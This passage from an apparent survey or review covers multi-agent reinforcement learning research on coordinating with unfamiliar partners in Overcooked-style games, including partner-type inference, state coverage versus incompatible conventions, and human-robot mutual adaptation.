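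### One, two or three different cooks

Teiletche and colleagues then varied the number of different partners from one to eight. They kept the pool at eight places, filling it with copies where necessary, and kept the total amount of training the same. They generated five new populations for each size, so the results include chance variation in what the language model wrote.

Every agent trained with one or two different partners scored around zero with at least one scripted cook. With three or more training partners, the score with the worst cook jumped, reaching an average of up to 39. The average score across all four cooks rose by 34% when the fourth training partner was added and then levelled off, as did the variety of the descriptions.

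A score near zero probably means that the agent failed with a serving cook, because a cook who loads onions earns about 12 points by itself. If half of all generated partners left the onions to the agent, three out of four populations of two would include at least one such partner. If one were enough for the agent to learn from, the chance of five failures out of five would be about one in a thousand. So either the language model seldom writes such a cook among the first two, or the agent needs more than one to learn from.

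By contrast, training with Knott's 20 planners worked no better than training with one. Each planner could do the whole job, so adding another didn't necessarily leave the agent a new part of the work to do.

### A lead that rests on one cook

Across all four cooks, the PopGen agent averages 121 points and CoMeDi's agent 86. This lead comes entirely from the cook who fills and starts the pot. With the other three, the PopGen agent averages 47 and CoMeDi's agent 88. But in the other games Teiletche and colleagues tried, the PopGen agent had the highest average with all 12 scripted partners.

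The weakest result is with the cook who only fills the pot. The PopGen agent serves 0.72 soups per game with this cook and 8.14 with the one who also starts the pot. The best possible scores with the two cooks are probably close, because the scripts differ by only one step, which the agent could do itself with little effort. So even the best method seems to miss most of the available reward with the first cook. The agent may have had little practice at starting the pot because its training partners usually did it.

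The choice of test cooks may also favour PopGen. The researchers never showed the scripted cooks to the language model, but short written descriptions tend to produce partners who, like these cooks, are defined by one part of the job. An "onion-to-pot master", for example, is much like a cook who only fills the pot. Fictitious co-play had a similar advantage when Strouse and colleagues tested it with half-trained partners.

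Wang and colleagues use a broader set of held-out partners, including a script that only loads onions, one that only plates and serves, one that does the whole job, and partners trained by reinforcement learning. They divide each score by an estimate of the best possible score with that partner, so the agent isn't penalized for a slow cook. CoMeDi was again the strongest existing method. In Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, however, its good average came mainly from its scores with the self-play partners, while ROTATE, which keeps training new partners to expose the agent's weaknesses, did well more consistently across partners.

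The PopGen experiment involved no people, and Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge that a study with people would be needed to show whether the method helps them. A person who prefers to load onions will probably start the pot after seeing it sit idle for a while, but the scripted cook never will. This makes the scripted cook more predictable than a person, but harder to work with for an agent that has forgotten that step.

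## Incompatible conventions or unfamiliar states: three diagnoses of the failure

Most of the agents that failed with the scripted cooks had never had to do the half of the job that the cooks left undone. Agents that can do the whole job also fail with fixed partners, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the agent and its partner follow incompatible conventions. The other is that the partner leads the agent into states it never encountered in training, for which its network has learned nothing useful.

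The two explanations differ in what the agent would need to know. Q(s, a, π') is the highest expected reward the team can still earn if the agent takes action a in state s with partner π'. If the same action maximizes Q in state s for every partner, an agent that chooses a different one hasn't learned what to do in that state, and practice there should fix the mistake even if its only partner is a copy of itself. If the best action depends on π', practice with a copy teaches the agent only what suits the copy, and the agent also needs some sign of which partner it has.

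This suggests an experiment in which agents practise in more states but get no new partners. Scores with strangers should rise towards self-play scores if unfamiliar states cause the failure, and stay about the same if clashing conventions do.

Watching agents fail is less informative, because the two causes tend to occur together. When a clockwise cook meets an anticlockwise one in Coordination Ring, their conflicting conventions put both in a position that self-play rarely produces. Unfamiliarity may then account for most of the lost time, since a cook who has practised getting out of that position might lose ten steps, while one who hasn't may stand there for the rest of the game.

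### More states, same partner

Gessler and colleagues use a toy game to show that a failure can look like a clash of conventions without being one. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of N buttons. The animal and the button together determine which of 2N bulbs lights up, with odd numbers for one animal and even numbers for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong.

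Ten pairs learned the game separately through self-play and failed when the researchers swapped their partners. Each Bob had learned to answer only the bulbs his own Alice tended to light. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice. The right answer to a given bulb is the same whoever lit it, so Bob only needed training on more bulbs.

The researchers then ran the experiment in the five standard kitchens. They had ten agents play one another, stored every tenth state, and trained each agent with copies of itself, starting each game from a randomly chosen stored state. They repeated this ten times during training, without increasing the total amount of training. Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages had almost no gap to close. These are the average scores in the other three:

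| Kitchen | Ordinary training: own partner | Ordinary training: strangers | More states: own partner | More states: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures come largely from poor coverage of states, and that the original Overcooked is therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination. The evidence is strong in Forced Coordination, where 87% of the gap disappeared, but 58% disappeared in Counter Circuit and only 40% in Coordination Ring. The ring is also where one would most expect a real clash of conventions, since either direction works equally well. Scores with strangers doubled there, but a gap of 71 points remained.

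The experiment may also overstate what coverage alone can do. The stored states came from games among the same ten agents that were later paired in the test, so each agent had practised in the kinds of positions its test partners produced. All ten also drew on the same store. If it held more states with both cooks halfway round the ring clockwise than anticlockwise, every agent would have had a reason to continue clockwise, and the ten could have moved towards one convention without training together.

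For fixed partners, a bigger problem is that both cooks in each test pair had the wider training. When two of them met in a corridor, either could back out. A fixed partner has no such training, so the agent must always be the one to back out. This may partly explain why starting games from human play improved the agents' results in Knott and colleagues' tests but did not raise their average reward with held-out partners.

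### Kitchens where coverage is not enough

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to create problems that wider coverage could not solve. Each cook sees only nearby squares, the recipe varies, and in the new layouts only one cook can see the sign that shows it. The other cook needs to know the recipe to make the right soup.

The layouts differ in how the informed cook can communicate the recipe. In the first type, the informed cook can press a button that reveals it, for a small penalty. The second has no button, but both cooks find out whether a delivered soup was correct, so they could work out a code during the game. In the third, the informed cook can only start the recipe and let the other see which ingredient goes into the pot.

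Self-play agents tend to invent private signals instead, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. The table gives scores in the simpler layout of each type. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

| How the recipe can get across | Self-play: own partner | Self-play: strangers | More states: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid button | 154 | −55 | −17 |
| Feedback after delivery | 145 | −81 | −55 |
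| Watching the other cook | 172 | 36 | 112 |

Practice in more states helped most in the third type, which fits the distinction made with Q. An ingredient in the pot is evidence of the recipe no matter who put it there, whereas the meaning of an onion on the counter depends on what a particular pair settled on. But in the larger layout of the third type, the gap between performance with own partners and with strangers barely changed, from 140 to 138, so having meaningful signals isn't always enough. In these layouts, agents that have practised in many states still fail because they have no shared convention.

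### Many kitchens, one partner

Changing the kitchen also widens the range of states. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained an agent with copies of itself in a newly generated layout each time. The agent maximizes the average of J_m(π, π) over layouts, where π is its policy and J_m is the expected team reward in layout m. Both players use π, so the agent never meets a different partner during training.

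It isn't obvious why training on changing kitchen layouts should help an agent work with unfamiliar partners. In a single kitchen, an agent can memorize a route and rely on its copy to do the same. When the pots and counters keep moving, it has to learn rules that depend on where things are, and separately trained agents may arrive at similar rules. It also sees far more arrangements of cooks and objects.

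Jha and colleagues first tested this in a small grid, where two players start on opposite sides and must stand on different green squares. Each step subtracts 1 point, and each step with both squares occupied adds 3. In the standard layout, both squares are equally far from both players, so one pair may learn that the red player goes up and the blue player goes down, while another pair learns the reverse.

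Agents trained by self-play in the standard layout did badly with strangers. Fictitious co-play did better there but failed when the squares moved. The agent trained across layouts had never seen the standard one, yet it scored 0.931 with strangers, where 1 is the maximum. An agent that always responded perfectly to its partner would score 0.955, because it takes three steps to reach the squares:

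(−3 + 97 · 2) / 200 = 0.955

The difference is about 4.8 points in a 100-step game. Each step of delay reduces the score by 3 points, so the agents reached their squares about a step and a half late on average.

This result makes the two explanations harder to separate. At the start, the best move depends on the partner, but once the partner has moved up, its position reveals its choice and the best response is to go down. An agent that has practised with players in many different positions can learn this response, while a self-play agent in the standard layout rarely sees both players heading for the same square. When everything is visible, incompatible conventions can become a problem of unfamiliar states within a few steps. A fixed partner should make this game easier, since two adaptable agents may both change direction at once.

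Jha and colleagues then built a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ Overcooked kitchens. It starts from the walls of one of the five standard layouts, places the pots, dispensers and serving areas at random, and ensures the kitchen is solvable. Each agent trained for three billion steps, and the comparison methods trained for just as long. People scored higher with the cross-environment agent than with agents trained on varied partners, and they rated it above every other agent as a partner. But people adapt too, so this doesn't show how the agent would do with a partner that never adapts.

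### Conventions that survive a change of kitchen

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports a less favourable result for training across layouts, in a game where two players earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. The agent trained across layouts did well when the goals moved to new places, but its score dropped when it played with a new partner. When both the partner and the layout were new, it earned about half as much as an agent trained with both varied partners and varied layouts.

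This is better evidence for incompatible conventions than most results in Overcooked. Goals had appeared all over a small grid in training, so a new partner probably created few unfamiliar positions. The agent also knew how to reach either goal, but it seems to have lacked a way to settle on one with a stranger. The Counter Circuit cooks who disagreed about whether to turn to the pot or move left also came from a population trained across a very wide range of kitchens, and they still had different habits.

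The paper's own method, cross-environment co-play, is fictitious co-play with generated kitchens in both stages. The final agent also learns to predict the next state from what it has seen and the action it has chosen. To do this well, it has to anticipate its partner's move.

This agent had the best cross-play results on the five standard kitchens. It had never trained in them, whereas the single-kitchen methods had trained separately in each one. In 100 other generated kitchens, the single-kitchen methods failed, and this agent beat the one trained across kitchens by self-play. People earned significantly more with it than with any of the five other agents they tried, and rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to interfere.

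It is unclear how much of this comes from meeting more conventions, because the method adds frozen partners, half-trained partners and the prediction task all at once. Cross-play scores fell clearly when the researchers removed the prediction task. They also report that Jha and colleagues had gotten poor results with standard networks when combining varied partners with varied kitchens. The drop in the two-goal game is therefore better evidence about conventions than the final agent's lead in Overcooked.

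The results so far suggest that unfamiliar states account for much of the loss in the original kitchens, where both cooks can see everything. Conventions matter more when a private signal carries the information, or when two choices are equally good.

### The case for rigid conventions in Cramped Room

Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, attribute a failure in Cramped Room to conventions. They compare MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, with Disco103, a learning rule that other researchers found by automated search in single-agent games. More broadly, they ask how much of a team's progress is due to the agent itself.

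Let F₀ and F₁ be the agent before and after training, and P₀ and P₁ its partner before and after training. Luo and Li measure all four pairings and split the team's gain into three parts:

J(F₁, P₁) − J(F₀, P₀) =
[J(F₁, P₀) − J(F₀, P₀)]
+ [J(F₀, P₁) − J(F₀, P₀)]
+ [J(F₁, P₁) − J(F₁, P₀) − J(F₀, P₁) + J(F₀, P₀)]

The first bracket is what the agent gains with its untrained partner, the second is what the partner gains with the untrained agent, and the third is what appears only when both have trained. In a task where simulated robots travel to goals, a Disco103 team improved by 1.066 after a fairly short training run. The agent's own part was −0.119, so the other two parts together accounted for slightly more than the whole improvement.

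This is a useful warning about team scores, but the third part does not measure convention. In Forced Coordination, for example, an untrained cook delivers almost nothing with any partner, so nearly all the gain from training would appear in the third part. Yet after practising in more states, Gessler's agents scored 200 with their own partners and 193 with strangers in that kitchen. Their skill carried over to new partners, as long as the partner could do the other half of the work.

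Luo and Li therefore also test the trained agents with ten held-out partners: four cloned models, four briefly trained reinforcement-learning agents, and two scripted cooks that can do every part of the job. In Cramped Room, the MAPPO agent averaged 18.49 with its own partner and 2.99 with the held-out partners, while the Disco103 agent averaged 2.81 with its own partner and 9.96 with the held-out partners. With the held-out partners, the MAPPO agent spent 28.13% of its time in collisions or blocked movement, compared with 12.77% for Disco103. Luo and Li conclude that MAPPO had locked its agents into rigid conventions.

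### What the scores mean in soups

At 20 points per soup, a score of 18.49 is less than one soup per 400-step game. The MAPPO pairs delivered nothing in 53% of their games. Gessler's self-play agents delivered about 13 soups in the same layout, even with strangers. Conventions can matter in Cramped Room, since Lauffer and colleagues found an anticlockwise partner there that ruined a self-play agent's score. But the MAPPO agents usually failed to deliver a soup even with their own partners, so they had hardly learned a working convention that could be rigid.

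Training was probably too short. Luo and Li report 262,160 training steps in the text but 92,160 in the captions of two results tables. The self-play partners in fictitious co-play each trained for a billion steps. In Luo and Li's robot task, Disco103 trailed MAPPO with held-out partners after about 131,000 steps but led after about a million. The ranking from a short run in Overcooked could easily change with longer training too.

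The published losses also show how the agents scored before training. Luo and Li report each agent's score with the held-out partners and how much it changed, so subtracting the change gives the untrained agent's score.

| Average score | MAPPO | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten held-out partners, after training | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Ten held-out partners, before training | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Two scripted cooks, after training | 11.5 | 47.2 |
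| Two scripted cooks, before training | 63.5 | 64.0 |

Both untrained agents did better than either trained one. The study also tested a third method, a learned optimizer called OPEN, and trained the partner in two ways for each method. In all six combinations, training made the agent worse with the held-out partners, and Disco103's advantage is that its performance fell less.

Almost all of the loss came from the two scripted cooks. With the other eight partners, the MAPPO agent averaged about 0.9 points after training, or one soup every 23 games, and the Disco103 agent about 0.6, or one every 31. Disco103's overall lead with strangers therefore comes from games with the two scripted cooks, who could already do the job.

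### Collisions and losses with different partners

If collisions explained the loss, one would expect them to rise most with the partners where the score fell most. The changes for the MAPPO agent show the opposite pattern:

| Held-out partners | Change in score | Change in collision rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Four cloned models | −0.2 | +28.6 |
| Four reinforcement-learning agents | +1.7 | +12.4 |
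| Two scripted cooks | −52.0 | +8.3 |

The scripted cooks make up a fifth of the partners, so they contribute about 1.7 points (0.2 × 8.3) to the overall rise of 18.1 points in the collision rate. The score changes by −9.8 points overall. The scripted cooks contribute −10.4 points to that change, partly offset by a small gain with the reinforcement-learning agents. Most of the 28.13% therefore comes from games with partners who would have delivered almost nothing anyway.

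OPEN is a clearer counterexample. After training, its agent collided with the scripted cooks less often, by 6.6 percentage points, but still lost 31.6 points. A few collisions at a critical spot may matter more than many elsewhere. An agent can also hinder the other cook without colliding, perhaps by standing where that cook needs to work or putting the wrong object in the way. The collision rate cannot distinguish these cases.

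The study seems to show trained agents getting in the way of competent cooks, but it doesn't show why. The agents might be following half-learned habits that conflict with the cooks' script. They might also have reached unfamiliar states, since a scripted cook who keeps delivering soup produces situations the agents seldom saw in training. Or they may not have learned the task.

### The missing comparison: an idle teammate

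The untrained agents' scores show a problem with judging any agent by its score with a fixed partner. A score of 60 is impressive if the partner would have earned nothing without help, but poor if the partner would have earned 60 anyway. Studies should therefore report what each fixed partner earns with an idle teammate, or at least with an untrained one.

With H for the fixed partner, g for the gold-standard agent trained with it and 0 for an idle teammate, the agent's contribution can be expressed as

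[J(π, H) − J(0, H)] / [J(g, H) − J(0, H)].

A value of 1 means the agent does as well as one trained for this partner. A value of 0 means it adds nothing, and a negative value means the partner would do better if the agent stood still. When the denominator is zero or very small, the partner leaves the agent almost nothing to add, so the ratio isn't useful and the raw scores are better.

In a narrow kitchen, an idle cook standing in the corridor may reduce the score to zero, which would make almost any agent look helpful. A fair comparison would place the idle cook out of the way or give results for several positions. An untrained network usually wanders about, so comparison with one instead shows whether training has improved on aimless movement. Luo and Li's agents showed no such improvement.

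The baseline also helps narrow down the cause. An agent that scores below an idle teammate is obstructing its partner, while one that scores about the same may be stuck or lack the skill its partner needs. Neither result separates clashing conventions from unfamiliar states, since a cook who always goes clockwise and one who freezes in a corridor can block the same path. To tell them apart, researchers could give the agent practice in more states, as Gessler and colleagues did, and leave the fixed partner unchanged. If the agent then rises from below the idle score to near the gold standard, its convention was probably not the main problem.

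## Recognising during play what a partner will and will not do

An agent that has trained in many states and learned several conventions still has to find out what kind of partner it has. It must usually do this without further training, because researchers freeze its network before the test.

A frozen network can still adapt to its partner if its input includes the past, because freezing fixes only how the network turns a history into an action, and the history grows with every step. The same network can act differently beside a cook who has just fetched two onions than beside one who has been waiting at the pot. The agent needs this history whenever the current state doesn't show how the partners differ, as in Knott's memory tests.

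Bayes' rule shows how to turn such a history into a belief about the partner. Write b_t for the partner's action at step t and s_t for the state. After n steps,

P(type | history) ∝ P(type) · P(b₁ | s₁, type) · … · P(b_n | s_n, type),

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a partner either only loads the pot or only serves, and the agent starts with no idea which. In this invented example, a loader steps towards the onions with probability 0.6 and a server with probability 0.2.

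| Step | Partner's move | Probability for a loader | Probability for a server | Belief that it is a loader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.50 |
| 1 | Towards the onions | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Away from them | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Towards the onions | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

If fetching a dish earns 20 points with a loader and nothing with a server, and fetching an onion does the reverse, the dish is now worth 16.4 points on average and the onion 3.6. The agent should fetch the dish, though it may have to revise that choice a few steps later.

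To act this way, an agent needs to predict what each type of partner would do and to have a good response to each. Recent methods differ mainly in where these predictions and responses come from.

### A partner model that nobody trained for

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, supplied neither. Their agents had an ordinary recurrent network, which carries 128 numbers forward from each step to the next, and learned only from the team's reward. Partners differed in how quickly they prepared ingredients and how quickly they served soup. The agent could use an extra action to assign its partner to either job.

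After training, the researchers tried to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory with a linear classifier. At the start of a game, the classifier did no better than one trained on random data. It improved as the game went on, most of all for agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs. Agents that had trained with the same variety but could not assign jobs held the least information about the partner's speeds in memory, less even than agents trained with a single partner. The researchers conclude that an agent forms a model of its partner when it has some control over what the partner does.

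The agents trained with one partner complicate this a little, because their memory still contained some information about speed even though they never had a reason to tell partners apart. Perhaps any record of recent events in the kitchen would contain some. An agent that can assign both jobs may also see its partner do both, which would put more information in its memory whether or not the agent uses it.

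The job assignments are better evidence that the agents used what they remembered. Agents trained with varied partners matched jobs to speeds more closely than agents without memory or agents trained with one partner, and they earned more. In another test, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a 600-step game with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production dropped and then recovered in all three kitchens, as the agent moved its partner from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving. The agent had practised for this, since about half of its training games included a swap.

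Agents could adapt even without seeing their partner. When they could observe only their own square and what they were holding, agents trained with varied partners delivered 9.4 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.1 for agents without memory.

The partners in the job-assignment tests always took the job they were given, so the results cover partners who are slow at a job but not partners who refuse it.

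### A list of types, and a rule for changing one's mind

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, a method that keeps an explicit list of partner types. A network trained on recorded games among a population of agents learns to compress 50 steps of play into eight numbers and to predict the player's next actions from them. The method then groups similar sets of numbers into types. The network can also play as a partner of any type, so the agent trains with these generated partners and learns which actions to favour with each type.

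During play, each type c has a weight w_c and predicts the partner's next action. If p_c is the probability it gave to the action the partner then took, the weights change as follows, where K is the number of types:

v_c = w_c · p_c^0.2 / (w₁ · p₁^0.2 + … + w_K · p_K^0.2)

new w_c = 0.6 · v_c + 0.4 / K

The agent responds to the type with the highest weight. The formula for v is Bayes' rule with a power of 0.2 instead of 1, which weakens the effect of the evidence. The formula for the new w then divides 40% of the total weight equally among the K types, so no type's weight falls below 0.4/K.

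The researchers tested the sharing by replacing the partner halfway through a 2,400-step game. Without sharing, the agent failed to recognise the new partner and earned less in the second half. This is expected because without sharing, the weights add up evidence from the whole game. If the new partner's actions are as informative as the old one's, the new evidence takes all 1,200 remaining steps to cancel the old.

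But sharing also makes the agent discount older evidence. When new actions favour no type, any lead shrinks by 40% at each update, so less than 8% of it is left after five. The weights therefore mostly reflect the partner's recent actions. This helps when the partner keeps changing, but it makes a partner who never changes harder to identify, because weak evidence doesn't add up over a long time.

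The paper also cites a guarantee that a rule of this kind predicts nearly as well as the best sequence of types that switches only a few times. The guarantee does not cover team reward, and it assumes a sharing rate suited to the number of switches. A rate of 0.4 would suit a partner who changed type every few steps.

The main test used a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes and time limits. It included 12 held-out partners with private rewards. These are the average scores when the training population also had private rewards. The middle column shows GAMMA, an earlier method that generates partners in a similar way but doesn't sort them into types.

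| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Plain best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

In Forced Coordination, a plain best response to the population came first with all three populations the researchers tried, although by less than two standard errors each time. The researchers suggest that the layout already divides the work clearly, so there is less to gain from recognising a partner's type. Many generated partners are also inept, so in this kitchen the agent earns little reward with them and learns little. The training scheme made this worse by choosing difficult partners more often, which is the risk Villin and colleagues had found in their prisoner's dilemma.

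The researchers also recruited 119 people, who played in three of the kitchens. Teams with the TALENTS agent scored significantly higher than teams with either alternative.

### Switching between ready-made best responses

The TALENTS agent is a single network whose preferences shift with the partner's type. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, instead train a separate best response for each group of similar partners and choose among them during the game. They measure similarity by comparing cross-play with self-play:

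s(A, B) = [J(A, B) + J(B, A)] / [J(A, A) + J(B, B)]

The clockwise and anticlockwise cooks in the invented table from the start score 20/400, or 0.05, so they would belong in different groups.

For each group, a network learns to predict what a partner from that group will do next, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. Another network learns the same task from all groups together. At every step, the agent compares the networks' predictions over the game so far and uses the best response for the group whose network's predictions have been closest to the general network's. At the start, it has no history to compare, so it chooses a best response at random.

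With ten training partners, this method matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't. Its lead in Counter Circuit grew as the training pool increased from 5 partners to 75. This fits the suggestion that Knott's 20 planners were too varied for one network to learn from.

Ni and colleagues also varied how much history the agent used. Performance generally rose with longer histories, up to the full 400 steps. Old evidence becomes misleading after a partner is swapped, but their test partners kept the same policy throughout.

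### Learning from the last five games

The agent in *CooT* is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and its input includes its last five games with the current partner. The researchers used 36 partners with private rewards and trained a best response to each. The transformer learned to use earlier games with a partner to predict the action that the best response to that partner would take in a given state. It starts with no earlier games in its input when it meets a new partner, and its network does not change during play.

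In each kitchen, the agent played 50 games with each of 10 to 15 unfamiliar partners. On average, it reached 57% of the best response's score, compared with 44% for an agent trained by hidden-utility self-play, the method of Yu and colleagues.

Much of this lead may have little to do with recognising partners. About three quarters of the difference in points comes from one kitchen, Bothway Coordination, where an imitator with no memory scored 99, almost as much as CooT's 102. A version of Coordination Ring with several recipes gives better evidence that recognising partners helps. CooT scored 46 there, while the imitator with no memory scored 9 and one that remembered the current game scored 22. In the ordinary Coordination Ring, CooT had no lead over hidden-utility self-play.

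The researchers tested how quickly CooT could adjust by switching its partner between games in Coordination Ring. One partner was rewarded for staying on the same square, another was penalised for it, and a third was heavily penalised for picking up dishes. The researchers counted how many games CooT needed to reach its usual score with the new partner.

| Pair of partners | Games needed, first to second | Games needed, second to first |
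|---|---|---|
| Keeps moving, stays put | 6 | 5 |
| Keeps moving, avoids dishes | 6 | 2 |
| Stays put, avoids dishes | 2 | 1 |

The agent took an average of 3.67 games to recover across all six switches, but longer for switches between the partner who kept moving and the one who stayed put. The agent's memory holds five games, so it recovered at about the time its last game with the old partner dropped out of it.

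A longer memory of past games made the agent perform worse. The researchers think older games become a poor guide to the partner's behaviour because the partner acts differently as the agent adjusts to it. Even a partner with a fixed policy can act differently, because it responds to changes such as a fuller pot or a clearer corridor.

In a study with 36 people, half chose CooT as the best of four agents, and it had the highest average score. The participants rated its ability to adapt at 3.1, only slightly above the 2.9 for an agent trained with maximum-entropy partners.

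### Working out which abilities a partner lacks

A partner type learned in one kitchen may not apply in another. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, therefore estimate whether the partner can chop, handle plates, deliver and so on, since these capabilities should carry over. Their agent needs no population of training partners.

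After each completed task, the method draws 500 possible combinations of the partner's abilities. A planner simulates how the pair would have done the task under each combination, and the method keeps those whose simulated game resembles the real one. If more than half of the remaining combinations include chopping, the agent assumes its partner can chop when it plans the next task.

In a simulated household with 20 abilities, the agent's errors about its partner's abilities fell almost to zero within five tasks. In a version of Overcooked with ten abilities, the agent was still wrong about roughly a fifth of them after five tasks, though it gave its partner far fewer impossible jobs. For two of the three kinds of partner, its plans matched what the partner wanted to do hardly any better than before. Several ways of sharing the work were about equally good, so the agent couldn't work out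 which convention its partner preferred from the partner's abilities alone.

People's abilities were harder to infer than those of simulated partners. Fifteen people each played 15 games in which the researchers had disabled some of their actions. The method misjudged 46% to 75% of the players' abilities, because people seldom followed the single plan it used for each combination of abilities. When the researchers compared each game with up to 50 plans per combination, the error rate fell to between 27% and 39%.

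That is a large improvement, but the estimate is still not very useful. For people who could not handle lettuce, onions or tomatoes, the improved method was wrong about 29% of the abilities. Assuming that they could do everything would have been wrong about 30%, because they lacked three of the ten.

### How long recognition takes

These methods need very different amounts of time, and the results don't allow an exact ranking, because the kitchens and the partners differ.

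| Method | When it updates | Evidence on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues | Every step | Recover from a swap within the last 300 steps of a 600-step game |
| TALENTS | Every step | Adjusts to a swap within the last 1,200 steps of a 2,400-step game |
| Best-response selection of Ni and colleagues | Every step | Gains over a single best response within 400 steps |
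| CooT | Every step, with earlier games added between games | One to six games after a swap |
| Capability estimation of Tisnikar and colleagues | After each task | About five tasks in simulation |

When a partner stays for only one game, only methods that can adjust within that game are much help. The TALENTS paper also tests PACE, which rewards an agent during training for actions that help it identify its partner. PACE averaged 313 points and TALENTS averaged 606. The paper attributes the difference to PACE needing several games to form a belief about its partner.

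Slow recognition may be worthwhile when a partner stays longer. Six games of adjustment take up 12% of a 50-game series, but 75% of the eight consecutive games people played with each agent in the CooT study.

### Cannot or will not

Tisnikar and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose human partner leaves a bulky object for it to carry. The person may be unable to lift the object or may prefer that the robot do it. Their method can't distinguish these cases because it estimates abilities but not preferences. They suggest that future methods model both.

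Watching a partner for longer may not show whether it can't do something or won't. Suppose a cook loads onions but never starts the pot. If a cook who can't start it and one who won't would take the same actions, Bayes' rule leaves the agent's relative belief in the two explanations unchanged, even after a thousand steps. While nothing changes, the agent should start the pot itself in either case.

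The difference matters when the agent considers waiting beside the full pot or, if the game allows it, asking the cook to start it. Both are a waste of time if the cook is unable to do it, but may work if it is only unwilling. Let u be the agent's probability that the cook is only unwilling, and q the chance that an unwilling cook agrees when asked. Let G be the points the team would gain from its agreement and k the points lost by asking. Asking is worthwhile if

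u · q · G > k.

In an invented example, u = 0.5, q = 0.3, G = 40 and k = 4. The expected gain from asking is 6 points and the loss is 4, so the agent should ask. If the cook does nothing, u falls to 0.35/0.85 (about 0.41), and the expected gain from asking again is 4.9 points. After a second failure it is 3.9, less than the loss, so the agent should stop. It should stop sooner if little of the game remains, because G shrinks with the time left. The same calculation applies to waiting, with k as the points lost while the pot stands idle.

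With a strictly fixed partner, q is zero, so it makes no practical difference whether the partner can't or won't. The distinction is useful only while the agent doesn't know whether its partner is fixed.

Other changes can also help show whether the cook is unable or unwilling to start a pot. If it starts one even once, it is able to. If it tries and fails, it probably can't, but Tisnikar and colleagues assume that partners know their own limits, and a cook that knows it can't start a pot would rarely try. A new task may help more, especially one where the team loses a lot if the cook doesn't start the pot, because an unwilling cook might then start it, while an unable one could not.

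This evidence is weaker when a partner has strong preferences of its own. An agent that assumes everyone wants the highest score might conclude that Yu's scripted tomato cook is unable to pick up onions, when it is only unwilling. That mistake can last, because an agent that is sure its partner can't do something has no reason to ask for it. The opposite mistake, taking inability for unwillingness, wastes some time on requests, but each failed request gives the agent a reason to reconsider.

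## When to follow a partner and when to test whether it can change

An agent that has recognised its partner's convention can follow it, but the partner may be able to switch to a better one. Methods that identify a partner only by watching, like that of Ni and colleagues, may not reveal this, because a partner who could switch may behave just like one who couldn't while the agent follows its convention. The agent can find out by probing, which means departing from the convention for a few steps to see whether the partner adapts. With a fixed partner, those steps usually earn no reward.

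### A robot that estimates how adaptable a person is

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) studies this decision in a task where a person and a robot called HERB carry a table through a door. There are two conventions: the robot faces the door or faces away from it. Facing the door is better because the robot's forward sensor can detect the door, but the person doesn't know this. At each step, both choose a direction to turn the table, and it turns only if they choose the same one.

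The robot's model of the person has one unknown number, the adaptability α. When the two follow different conventions, the person switches to the robot's at the next step with probability α and otherwise keeps their own. A person with α = 0 is a fixed partner, and one with α = 1 always switches. The model also allows a small probability of an unexpected action.

The robot starts by treating 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely values of α, and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. If we ignore the unexpected actions, one refusal to switch changes these probabilities to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. This lowers the chance that the person will switch at the next step from 0.5 to 0.25, and a second refusal lowers it to 0.17.

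A planner treats α as a hidden part of the state and computes the policy with the highest expected reward under the model, so the robot doesn't need a separate rule for when to stop insisting. In practice, the robot starts by turning the table the better way and gives in once it is confident that the person won't adapt.

Always insisting and always following are the two extremes of the same model. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) applies the model to an assistive robotic arm and notes that a robot that assumes α = 1 always goes for the better goal. If the robot assumes α = 0 and both goals have the same cost, it helps with whichever goal the person prefers.

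### What people did when the robot insisted

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the robot online with 69 people, who chose turns on a screen and watched videos of the result. To encourage people to prefer the worse convention, the researchers told them that the table started slightly turned towards it. They excluded anyone who preferred the better convention anyway.

Each person worked with one of three robots. The first always insisted on the better convention, the second used the adaptability model, and the third learned the person's preference through cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles for a while.

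With the adaptability model, 13 of 23 people (57%) ended up using the better convention, compared with 6 of 23 (26%) after cross-training (p = .036). A standard correction for small groups raises p to about .07, so the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Everyone switched when the robot always insisted, because they couldn't finish the task otherwise.

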